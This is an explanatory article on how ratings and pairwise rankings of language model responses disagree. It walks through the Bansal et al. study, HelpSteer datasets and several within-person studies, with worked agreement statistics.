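# Disagreement between rating-based and ranking-based human feedback on the same language model responses

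## Ratings, rankings and what it means for them to disagree

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to judge the models' responses. A rater reads a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and one or more responses to it, then gives either a rating, which scores a single response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 7, or a ranking, which puts two or more responses in order. Developers use both kinds of judgment to train models and to decide which of two models is better, but the two do not always favour the same response. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and rankings for the same pairs of responses and found that the two disagreed on close to 60 percent of the pairs, both for human raters and for a language model acting as rater.

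### The formats

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is short and slightly imprecise about the physics, while response B is accurate but dense. A rater scoring each response might give A a 5 and B a 4, perhaps without ever seeing the two together. The simplest rating scale has two points, the thumbs up and thumbs down beneath a chatbot's answer. Whatever the scale, a rating gives some information about a response's absolute quality. A 2 out of 7 marks a poor response even if the other response is worse.

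In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses side by side and picks the better one. Designs differ on whether the rater may decline to pick. Bansal and his co-authors offered "equal" as a third option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left that option out of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, because they wanted raters to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Raters could avoid choosing only by marking both responses invalid. Even so, 22 percent of the samples had no overall preference once the team averaged several raters' answers for each pair.

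Many comparison formats also record the strength of the preference, as in "A is slightly better". In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used three strengths in each direction, again with no tie, for a dataset of over 40,000 samples. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, that practitioners use "Likert scale" for both graded comparisons and ratings. The two differ in whether the number describes one response or a pair.

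With more than two responses, the rater can produce a listwise ranking, such as B, then A, then D, then C. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes raters who ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the method produces many comparisons from few rankings. Raters could declare ties, which the developers dropped before training.

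Raters can also give a partial order. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters only for the best of four texts, which gives the order of three of the six pairs. Best-worst scaling also asks for the worst, which gives the order of five. If B is the best of texts A to D and C is the worst, only the order of A and D is unknown. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains this with a similar example. More recently, raters for *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used this method to mark the most and least intense praise in each set of four sentences.

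### What the judgments are for, and why comparisons won out

Having people judge everything a language model writes during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training on ratings moves that number towards the score people gave, while training on comparisons pushes the preferred response's number above the other response's. Developers then adjust the language model to make responses with high numbers more likely, or they generate several responses and keep the one with the highest number. If ratings and comparisons favour different responses, the type of feedback used can therefore affect how the finished chatbot responds.

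Early work preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people seemed to give them more consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this as their main reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their controlled test of the two formats used an artificial judge, so it measured the effect on training, not human consistency. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. When Ziegler and colleagues moved to text, they also noted that people in their early experiments had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers.

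Annotation research offers more direct evidence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that best-worst choices were significantly more reliable than the same number of ratings for judging how positive or negative a piece of language is. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, suggests why ratings are noisy. One rater's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent across raters. The raters' orderings were somewhat closer to the group consensus when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings.

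Comparisons remain the norm. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as supplementary information, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that most large-scale pipelines rely mainly on two-way preferences. However, a comparison alone does not show how much better one response is or whether either is good, since a rater can prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers. The evidence on consistency suggests that comparisons are less noisy than ratings, but it does not settle whether the two formats measure the same thing. Ratings averaged over enough people might or might not favor the same response as comparisons do.

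### Turning ratings into winners

To compare ratings with rankings, a researcher has to express both in the same terms. Bansal and colleagues treated the response with the higher rating as the implied winner of the pair, and equal ratings as a tie. This conversion discards the size of the gap, so ratings of 7 and 1 yield the same implied winner as ratings of 5 and 4. Rankings can't be converted back into ratings, because "A is better" does not fix any particular scores. The rule also produces ties when the rating scale is coarse. Wang and colleagues remark that on the five-point scale behind HelpSteer2, two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable.

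The table below shows ten invented pairs, with ratings from 1 to 7 and a comparison that allows ties.

| Pair | Rating of A | Rating of B | Implied winner | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A | A | match |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | A | A | match |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | A | A | match |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | A | B | reversal |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | A | tie | tie against winner |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | B | B | match |
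| 7 | 4 | 6 | B | B | match |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | tie | A | tie against winner |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | tie | B | tie against winner |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | tie | tie | match |

The mismatch rate is the share of pairs for which the two formats give different results, including pairs where one gives a tie and the other a winner. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. The reversal rate counts only pairs for which the formats give opposite winners. Pair 4 is the only reversal, so the rate is 10 percent of all pairs, or 17 percent of the six pairs for which both formats give a winner. A reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and the mismatch rate can be high even when reversals are rare.

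Some agreement would occur even if the two columns had nothing to do with each other, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. The ratings in the table favour A on five pairs and B on two, with three ties; the comparisons favour A on four and B on four, with two ties. Unrelated columns with those totals would match on a share of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34 of pairs. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the largest amount possible above it:

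κ = (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the six pairs where both formats picked a winner, the same calculation gives 0.67, so the handling of ties matters a good deal. A weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. If a reversal counts four times as much as one format giving a tie and the other a winner, the weighted kappa for the ten pairs is 0.53.

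Researchers in this area also often use kappa to measure how much different raters agree within one format. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 between raters' raw comparisons, and 0.878 after they removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner. Neither figure measures how well those comparisons match ratings.

### The assumption of a single latent utility

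People who expect ratings and rankings to agree usually assume that each rater attaches one number to each response to a given prompt. This number is called a latent utility because nobody observes it directly. When rating a response, the rater reports which step of the scale its number falls on, and when comparing two responses, the rater reports which has the larger number. Both reports contain some error.

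Christiano and colleagues built their reward model on a version of this idea. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

When two options have equal utility, a person has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the better option rises to 73 percent when the utilities differ by 1 and 95 percent when they differ by 3, so "wrong" choices are more common between close options. The team added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends this reasoning to many other kinds of feedback, treating each as a noisy choice governed by one reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) considers both ratings and comparisons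 within that framework.

If ratings and rankings reflect the same underlying utility, a rater who makes no errors and applies the scale in the same way to both responses will never give the lower rating to the response with the higher utility. Mismatches can still arise, because a seven-point scale cannot separate every pair, or because the rater may call a close pair equal even though their ratings differ. Reversals, in which the rating and the ranking favor opposite responses, can only come from error, from a difference between raters, or from a utility that changes with the format.

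Psychologists use the term "procedure invariance" for the requirement that the order should stay the same when the method changes. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012) compares this to weighing objects. An object has a definite mass, so different instruments ought to agree on which of two objects is heavier. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, adds that without such stability nobody can represent a person's preferences as maximising a utility. Slovic doubts that people meet the requirement, and argues from decades of experiments that they often construct a preference as they answer.

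Because the assumption allows for error, some disagreement between formats is not evidence against it. People also disagree with themselves within one format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The group was small, and it judged only responses that draw on stored information about the user. Still, a researcher who finds that ratings and comparisons match on two pairs out of three would want to know how often people repeat their own choices before attributing the mismatch to the format.

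### Same responses, same or different people

A test of the two formats must also use the same prompts and responses for both. If one group rates answers to easy prompts and another compares answers to hard ones, no pair of responses has both kinds of feedback, and any difference in the data may come from the prompts. Wang and colleagues list identical prompts and responses as the first condition for fairly contrasting models trained on ratings with models trained on comparisons. In 2024, they knew of no public dataset that met all their conditions.

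The instructions for rating and ranking also have to match. The raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ratings from one phase could disagree with rankings from the other for that reason alone.

In a between-person design, different people use the two formats. Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate the responses in 500 pairs and 13 others compare them, with four judgments collected for every item. Nobody's ratings could influence their own comparisons, but any disagreement mixes the effect of the format with differences in taste between the two groups. If different people score the two responses in a pair, one lenient rater may also turn the weaker response into the implied winner.

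In a within-person design, the same people use both formats on the same responses. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference scored each response and then chose between them, and the InstructGPT raters scored every output from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set. This design removes differences between people, but raters may remember their scores when they compare responses. Someone who has just entered a 6 and a 4 may well pick the 6 to be consistent, so a low mismatch rate could overstate how well the formats agree. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters also had both responses in front of them when they gave their scores, and they might have scored a response differently if they had seen it alone.

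## The study that found disagreement on about 60 percent of pairs

In most of the mismatches behind the 60 percent rate from Bansal and colleagues, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Such pairs make up about three quarters of the mismatches for human raters. The two formats gave opposite winners on 14 percent of all pairs for human raters and on 9 percent for the AI judge (a language model doing the rater's job).

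### Collecting the judgments

All the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model trained to follow instructions. The team gave it about 5,200 prompts: 4,000 from Dolly, a collection of human-written prompts; 252 written by experts; and 1,000 from a collection of language tasks, excluding tasks that needed only a yes or no. Alpaca wrote five responses to each prompt, which makes ten possible pairs. The responses averaged around 50 words. Responses from one model are likely to resemble each other more than responses from two different chatbots, so the study probably contains many close pairs.

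The AI judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model the team chose partly because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4. It scored 24,600 responses individually on a scale of 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. About 42,000 pairs had both kinds of judgment.

The team drew 500 of these pairs at random and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $18 an hour to judge them. Each response received four ratings and each pair four comparisons, for a total of 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. The guidelines for both formats mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and let workers use their own judgment.

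To get one result per pair, the team combined the judgments of three of the four workers. When it measured agreement between workers, it took the majority vote for comparisons and picked an answer at random if all three workers differed. For ratings, it averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the team used the same rules for the main results, some mismatches come from the rules. For example, a response with scores of 4, 5 and 5 and another with 5, 5 and 6 would both round to 5 and count as a tie, even though their averages differ by two thirds of a point.

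### The two tables

The first table gives the results for human raters, as percentages of the 500 pairs. The rows show the result of the ratings, and the columns show the result of the comparison.

| Human raters | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Comparison: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 29.1 |
| Ratings: response 2 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
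| Ratings: tie | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 40.8 |
| Total | 32.0 | 37.1 | 30.9 | 100 |

The second covers the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Comparison: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 21.6 |
| Ratings: response 2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| Ratings: tie | 14.7 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 57.4 |
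| Total | 26.5 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 100 |

The formats match in the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For humans, these cells add up to 13.1 + 14.2 + 13.3 = 40.6 percent, which leaves a mismatch rate of 59.4 percent. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they add up to 7.4 + 6.9 + 27.7 = 42.0 percent, which leaves a mismatch rate of 58.0 percent. The paper's introduction swaps the two rates, giving 58 percent for humans and 59.4 percent for the AI judge. The swap matters little because the rates differ by only 1.4 points, and a sample of 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

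The other cells show what kind of mismatch occurred.

| Measure | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Tie against winner, share of all pairs | 12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3 = 45.0% | 14.7 + 15.0 + 9.7 + 9.7 = 49.1% |
| Opposite winners, share of all pairs | 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2% | 4.5 + 4.4 = 8.9% |
| A winner in both formats, share of all pairs | 13.1 + 14.2 + 7.8 + 6.4 = 41.5% | 7.4 + 6.9 + 4.5 + 4.4 = 23.2% |
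| Opposite winners, share of pairs with a winner in both formats | 14.2 / 41.5 = 34% | 8.9 / 23.2 = 38% |

(The human figures of 45.0 and 14.2 fall 0.2 short of 59.4 because the published cells are rounded.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that much of the data can yield contradictory preferences depending on the format. "Contradictory" describes the 14.2 percent better than the 59.4 percent, because a rater who scores two responses 6 and 6 and then prefers the first has added information without contradicting the scores. The distinction also matters in training. Developers drop ties when they train a reward model on comparisons, so a tie in one format and a winner in the other means one fewer training example, while a reversal would train the model toward the opposite preference.

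The reversals are still too common to dismiss. If the ratings were unrelated to the comparisons, the two formats would produce opposite winners on about half of the pairs where both produced a winner. The observed rates of 34 and 38 percent are closer to half than to zero. However, the human rate is based on only about 207 pairs, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 41 percent.

### Agreement beyond chance

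Cohen's kappa puts all nine cells into one number. The row and column totals give the agreement expected by chance, as in the ten-pair example. For the human raters:

Chance agreement = 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 + 0.408 × 0.309 ≈ 0.330

κ = (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330) ≈ 0.11

And for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

Chance agreement = 0.216 × 0.265 + 0.210 × 0.264 + 0.574 × 0.471 ≈ 0.383

κ = (0.420 − 0.383) / (1 − 0.383) ≈ 0.06

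Both values are close to zero. If the ratings and comparisons had the same totals but were unrelated, they would differ on 67 percent of the human pairs and 62 percent of the AI judge's pairs. The team found 59.4 and 58.0 percent. The headline figure therefore overstates how often the two formats contradict each other, but it also doesn't show how poorly a result in one format predicts the result in the other.

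Ties account for much of the disagreement. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, kappa rises to 0.32 for humans and 0.23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Pairs that tied in the ratings were only slightly more likely than other pairs to tie in the comparisons, although the difference should be large if a tie meant that two responses were equally good. When the human ratings tied, the comparison also tied on 33 percent of pairs (13.3 / 40.8), versus 30 percent when the ratings produced a winner. The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo are 48 and 46 percent.

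### Where the ties came from

Ties were more common in the ratings (40.8 percent) than in the comparisons (30.9 percent), as the designs of the two formats would suggest. Human raters scored about 80 percent of responses above 4 and gave many a perfect 7. Two responses that both get a 7 tie in the ratings, even if one would clearly win a side-by-side comparison. The comparison form also included a tie option, but workers were instructed on the form to use it sparingly.

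GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5 percent of responses and a 5 or 6 to most of the rest. A judge that picked 5 or 6 at random, with equal probability, would tie on half of all pairs. In the comparisons, the model could not declare a tie. The team asked for a choice twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, and recorded a tie whenever the choice changed with the order. This happened on 47.1 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if a coin toss had decided each answer.

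These order-dependent choices may not all be real ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, tested several models on pairs of similar answers and found a strong position bias in all of them, in most cases towards the answer that came first. A judge with a strong enough bias would choose whichever response came first both times, even when one was clearly better, and the pair would count as a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used school texts and student essays that people had already scored. It found that choices changed with the order mostly when the two texts were close in quality, which supports treating the changes as ties. But every model in that study also changed its choice on some pairs that people had placed far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 47.1 percent probably includes both real ties and pairs in which one response was clearly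 better.

The AI judge also received different instructions for the two formats. It was told to think step by step before giving a rating, but to answer comparisons with only its choice. Some of its mismatches may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from rating itself.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) later found the same imbalance in ties with a much stronger judge, GPT-5, which judged 7,000 pairs in both formats. The separate scores tied on 59.8 percent of pairs, and the comparisons, which allowed ties, tied on 3.9 percent. At most 3.9 percent of pairs can have tied in both formats, so at least 55.9 percent (59.8 − 3.9) had tied scores but a winner in the comparison. That is close to the earlier study's 60 percent disagreement, even without counting pairs where the two formats favored opposite responses.

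GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, which suggests that a finer scale alone does not remove ties. On 3,662 pairs, it gave both responses the same score although the benchmark's reference labels favoured one. When asked to compare the responses directly, it chose a winner on nearly all of these pairs, and 78.5 percent of those choices matched the labels. This judge could therefore often detect a difference between responses it had scored equally. *TrustJudge* (2025) has since defined a "conflict ratio" for AI judges, the share of pairs on which scores and comparisons are inconsistent. Like the mismatch rate, this ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from ties.

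### Checks on the result

Bansal and colleagues tested whether their mismatch rate depended on which workers they included. They drew three of the four workers at random, repeated this four times, and found that the rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This shows that no single worker's answers drove the result, but it is a weak test of whether a new group of workers would produce a similar rate, because any two draws share at least two of the three workers on each item and use the same 500 pairs.

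For the AI judge, the team varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Across three temperatures and 1,000 comparisons, the mismatch rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. They also tried other models:

| AI judge | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, temperature 0 (main result) | 58% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, temperature 0.5 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 (a dated version of the model) | 54% |
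| GPT-4 | 50% |

The rate seems to fall with the stronger model, but the sample is too small to be confident. The appendix lists the sample for the additional models as "50", with no unit, and gives an error of 4 points at 95 percent confidence. Fifty comparisons would have a margin of about plus or minus 14 points, and a margin of 4 points would require about 600 comparisons. The GPT-4 figure also has no breakdown, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 had fewer ties or fewer reversals.

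There is little evidence in the data that the disagreement arises because longer responses do better in one format than in the other. In the human comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses had the same average length, 49.5 words. Average length also stayed between 45 and 50 words for human scores from 2 to 7, with no upward trend.

The size of the rating gap mattered more. The team took the pairs in which one response was rated higher than the other and grouped them by the result of the comparison.

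| Result of the comparison | Average rating gap, humans | Average rating gap, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| Opposite winner | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Tie | 1.29 | 1.12 |

The gap between the two responses' scores was larger when ratings and rankings agreed. The difference is modest for humans and small for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose scores leave little room for one. The model gave whole-number scores, so the smallest possible gap is 1, and the average gap of 1.12 in its reversals means that at least 88 percent of them involved a single point. In a typical reversal in this data, a response that scored 5 was chosen over one that scored 6.

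The human comparisons show the same pattern. For each pair, the team counted votes for response 1 as +1, votes for response 2 as −1 and ties as 0, then added up the four votes. A total far from zero means that the workers agreed on a winner. The resulting score averaged 0.50 for matched pairs and 0.36 for mismatched ones, so workers were more divided on pairs where the two formats disagreed. The team calls this a "variation score", but a higher value means less disagreement.

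Both results suggest that mismatches are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal responses. Random error would produce this pattern, since a small slip is enough to change which response wins. A real change in what raters attend to would also produce it, because weighting accuracy and style slightly differently can change the winner too. Bansal and colleagues favour the second explanation, mainly because of comments they collected from raters and a third format in which people rated both responses together.

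### Different people in each format

The main weakness of the human data is that different workers gave the ratings and the rankings, so the effect of the format is mixed with differences between the two groups. With only 13 people in each group, a few workers with unusual tastes or careless habits could affect many pairs. The workers who gave ratings also scored each response separately, so different people may have scored the two responses in a pair.

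This objection doesn't apply to the AI judge's results, because one model gave both the ratings and the rankings. Its 58 percent disagreement rate is therefore useful supporting evidence, but the way its ties arose and the differences between its prompts could also explain the disagreement.

How much do people disagree when the format stays the same? Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three and found 62.7 percent agreement. Next to the 40.6 percent match between formats, this looks like strong evidence that the format matters. But the two percentages follow different scoring rules. The 62.7 percent gives half a point whenever only one side says "equal", whereas the 40.6 percent gives such pairs nothing. Applying the half-point rule to the human table gives

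40.6 + 0.5 × 45.0 = 63.1 percent

On equal terms, ratings and comparisons agreed about as often as one worker agreed with three others doing the same task. The workers do not seem to have been unusually inconsistent. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback, one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 66 percent of the time.

The workers who gave ratings also differed from each other. A fourth worker's score was on average 1.08 points away from the rounded average of the other three. On pairs where the ratings and comparisons led to opposite winners, the two responses' ratings were only 1.28 points apart on average, so replacing one rater with another could easily change which response won.

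Format could still account for some of the disagreement. The 63.1 percent is the rate of agreement between the combined judgments of two groups of three, and combining answers removes some individual error. Two groups using the same format should therefore agree more often than a single worker agrees with a group. If they would agree 70 percent of the time, for example, then something beyond ordinary disagreement between individuals lowered the figure to 63. The cause could be the format or a difference in taste between the two sets of 13 workers, and the study has no human data that could separate the two.

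## Studies in which the same people used both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had every student rater use both formats so that differences in taste between people would not affect the result. When the same student rated two responses and compared them at another time, the answers matched on 60 percent of pairs. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, where a different group of workers used each format, the answers matched on only 40.6 percent.

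### One person, two formats, at different times

Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course at the University of Birmingham judged 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Half of the pairs came from the part of the dataset about helpfulness and half from the part about harmlessness.

In the rating task, a student saw a conversation with one response and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the comparison task, the student saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave an hour of training but deliberately left "quality" undefined. Each student received about 40 conversations, did the two tasks at different times, and saw the items in a new order the second time. Two students judged every pair in both formats, so researchers can compare each student's judgments across formats and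 the two students' judgments within each format.

| What changed | Match | Tie against winner | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format (same person) | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |
| The person (both gave ratings) | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| The person (both made comparisons) | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |

The percentages are shares of all pairs. The study also includes a "soft" agreement rate, which counts a tie as agreeing with any verdict. The opposite-winner column is 100% minus that rate.

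Two students comparing the same responses chose opposite winners on 19 percent of pairs, while a single student's ratings and comparisons disagreed on the winner for 12 percent, so changing the format altered the result no more than changing the person did. This supports the suspicion that part of the mismatch in the earlier study came from using different people. With 720 pairs, the 12 and 14 percent figures are too close to tell apart.

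The format may still have an effect. People should agree with themselves more than with a stranger, but nobody in this study did the same task twice, so we can't tell how much higher than 60 percent their self-agreement could have been. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated their comparisons, agreed with themselves 68 percent of the time, though on a different kind of material.

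The reversal rate is a little higher when ties are excluded. The students called 20 percent of the comparisons a tie, so at most 20 percent of pairs tied in both formats. Another 28 percent tied in only one format. That leaves 52 to 72 percent of pairs with a winner in both formats, and the reversals, which are 12 percent of all pairs, make up 17 to 23 percent of these. The corresponding figure for two students who both made comparisons is about 28 percent.

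### Do the two tasks measure different things?

Dsouza and Kovatchev think they may. The same students judged the same responses in both tasks, but the labels correlated at only 0.55. Dsouza and Kovatchev also describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement between people within a format. In the full data, however, agreement across formats is stronger, as the kappas above show. Their description fits only after they remove the pairs on which the two students differed most. Kappa between people then rises to 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons, and kappa across formats rises to 0.56. But removing pairs because two people disagreed about them is bound to raise agreement between those two people, so the change tells us little about the formats.

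There is better support for their view in another of their results. They pooled all four judgments of each pair, from two people in two formats, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two sets of answers. It came to 0.40, the same as for the comparisons alone. Alpha is roughly the average agreement over the six ways of matching up four judgments, and the table above supplies four of the six. The other two both set one person's ratings against another person's comparisons. Calling that agreement x,

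(0.40 + 0.38 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 2x) / 6 ≈ 0.40, so x ≈ 0.31

If the formats differed only in how much random error they contained, x should fall between the values for two people rating (0.38) and two people comparing (0.40). It is lower than both, which suggests that each format captures something that different raters share and the other format misses. The estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures and treats alpha and kappa as interchangeable.

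With the same weighting, the table of human feedback from Bansal and colleagues gives a weighted kappa of about 0.20. Their design also changed the person and the format together, so this figure should be compared with 0.31 rather than 0.50. The remaining gap is probably due to the material. Their responses all came from one model and often tied in the ratings, whereas the students spread their scores fairly evenly even though they had only five points to use.

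### Pairs that divided people in only one format

Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether the same items produced disagreement in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three steps apart, on the 1-to-5 scale for ratings or on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" for comparisons. About 10 percent of items were ambiguous in the ratings and 13 percent in the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and unrelated sets of those sizes would score about 0.11.

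The paper concludes that the difficulty of judging depends more on the task than on the item. But some of the low overlap follows from the definitions. Suppose one student marks more generously than the other, scoring the two responses 5 and 4 where the other gives them 2 and 1. Their scores differ by three points on both responses, so the item is ambiguous in the ratings, but both students prefer the first response and would probably say so in a comparison.

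Chance also matters, because with only two people per item, a gap of three steps may just mean that one of them misread something. A second pair of students doing the same task might have produced a rather different list of ambiguous items. The overlap between the two pairs' lists would be the baseline for judging the 0.25.

### Ratings and preferences given in one sitting

Wang and colleagues report much closer agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the strength and direction of the preference. Annotators could see both responses throughout. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification.

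Much of that agreement comes from the procedure, because the annotators could compare the responses while scoring them and still remembered the scores when they stated a preference. They also had to justify the preference in writing, which gave them another reason to be consistent.

The team also averaged the answers. Between three and five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three preferences that were closest together, averaged them, and dropped the 10 percent of tasks where even those three were far apart. The ratings went through a similar cleaning. Averaging raises a correlation even if no individual becomes more consistent. If one person's ratings and preferences correlate at r, and the errors are independent between people who share the same tastes, then the averages over three people correlate at

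3r / (1 + 2r)

Substituting the 0.55 from Dsouza and Kovatchev gives 0.79. Averaging alone could therefore account for more than half of the difference between 0.55 and 0.90, before any effect from removing outliers or showing people two responses at once.

Of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 percent still had a preferred response. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their expectation that a preference can separate responses that share a score. That seems right, but annotators had no tie option, so even those who scored two responses equally had to pick one. The 45.5 percent is therefore the share of these pairs in which the picks agreed strongly enough that their average did not round to no preference. For example, if two annotators slightly preferred Response 1 and one slightly preferred Response 2, the average would be a third of a point, which rounds to no preference.

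Under the guidelines, annotators also had to prefer the shorter response when they thought two were tied in every other respect. If all three annotators preferred the same one of two equally rated responses, they may have noticed a difference in quality too small to show on the rating scale, or they may have been following the rule about length.

The published percentages also give a partial mismatch rate. Response 2 had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3 percent of pairs, Response 1 had the higher rating in 33.9 percent, and the remaining 26.8 percent were tied. Annotators still preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the tied pairs, or 12.2 percent of all pairs. In another 7.4 percent of all pairs, the ratings differed but the averaged preference was zero. In total, 19.6 percent of pairs were tied in one format but not in the other. Pairs where the two formats favored different responses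 would add to this total, though with a correlation of 0.90 there can't be many large reversals.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor dataset, Wang and colleagues instructed annotators that the helpfulness rating "should be consistent with preference ranking" and should determine how strong the preference is. "Slightly better" goes with a rating gap of 0 or 1 point, "better" with 1 or 2, and "much better" with 2 or more. Scoring Response 1 higher but preferring Response 2 would have broken the instructions. This is a sensible way to collect clean training data, which was the purpose of both datasets, but close agreement between the ratings and preferences would show mainly that annotators had followed the guidelines.

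### Translators who judged the same texts a year apart

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a much longer gap between formats. Professional translators judged the output of translation systems, including GPT-4. The same three people judged each translation in every format, working on single translations in 2023 and side-by-side pairs in 2024.

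For the single judgments, each translator labelled every error in the text as major or minor instead of rating the text directly. A formula then turned the labels into a score, with 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. In the side-by-side comparison, the translator said which version was better or much better, or that they were about the same. The team averaged the three translators' scores in each format.

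The winner implied by the error scores matched the comparison on 56.8 percent of pairs for Chinese to English and 54.0 percent for English to German. Ties can't account for all of the mismatches. For Chinese to English, the error scores tied on 7.4 percent of pairs and the comparisons on 18.6 percent, so at most 26 percent of pairs had a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Since 43.2 percent of pairs were mismatched, at least 17 percent had opposite winners. For English to German, the same subtraction gives at least 23 percent. Both figures are higher than the 12 percent for the Birmingham students, even though the annotators here were experienced professionals.

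Several things could have raised the rate. The team deliberately paired systems of similar quality. A year had passed, during which the translators worked on other projects. The translators also marked errors inconsistently when they saw one translation at a time. When two translations contained the same stretch of text and a translator had marked an error there in one of them, the same translator marked it in the other only 27 percent of the time for Chinese to English and 45 percent for English to German. These figures rose to 68 and 79 percent when the translators saw the two versions side by side. Marking a shared error in only one translation lowers that translation's score alone, which can easily change the implied winner.

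Song and colleagues included a third format, in which translators saw both versions and marked the errors in each. This makes it possible to vary separately what translators see and what they are asked to do.

| What changed | Mismatch, Chinese to English | Mismatch, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Only the display: marking errors in one version or in two side by side | 37.7% | 35.4% |
| Only the task: marking errors or choosing, both side by side | 37.4% | 37.1% |
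| Both | 43.2% | 46.0% |

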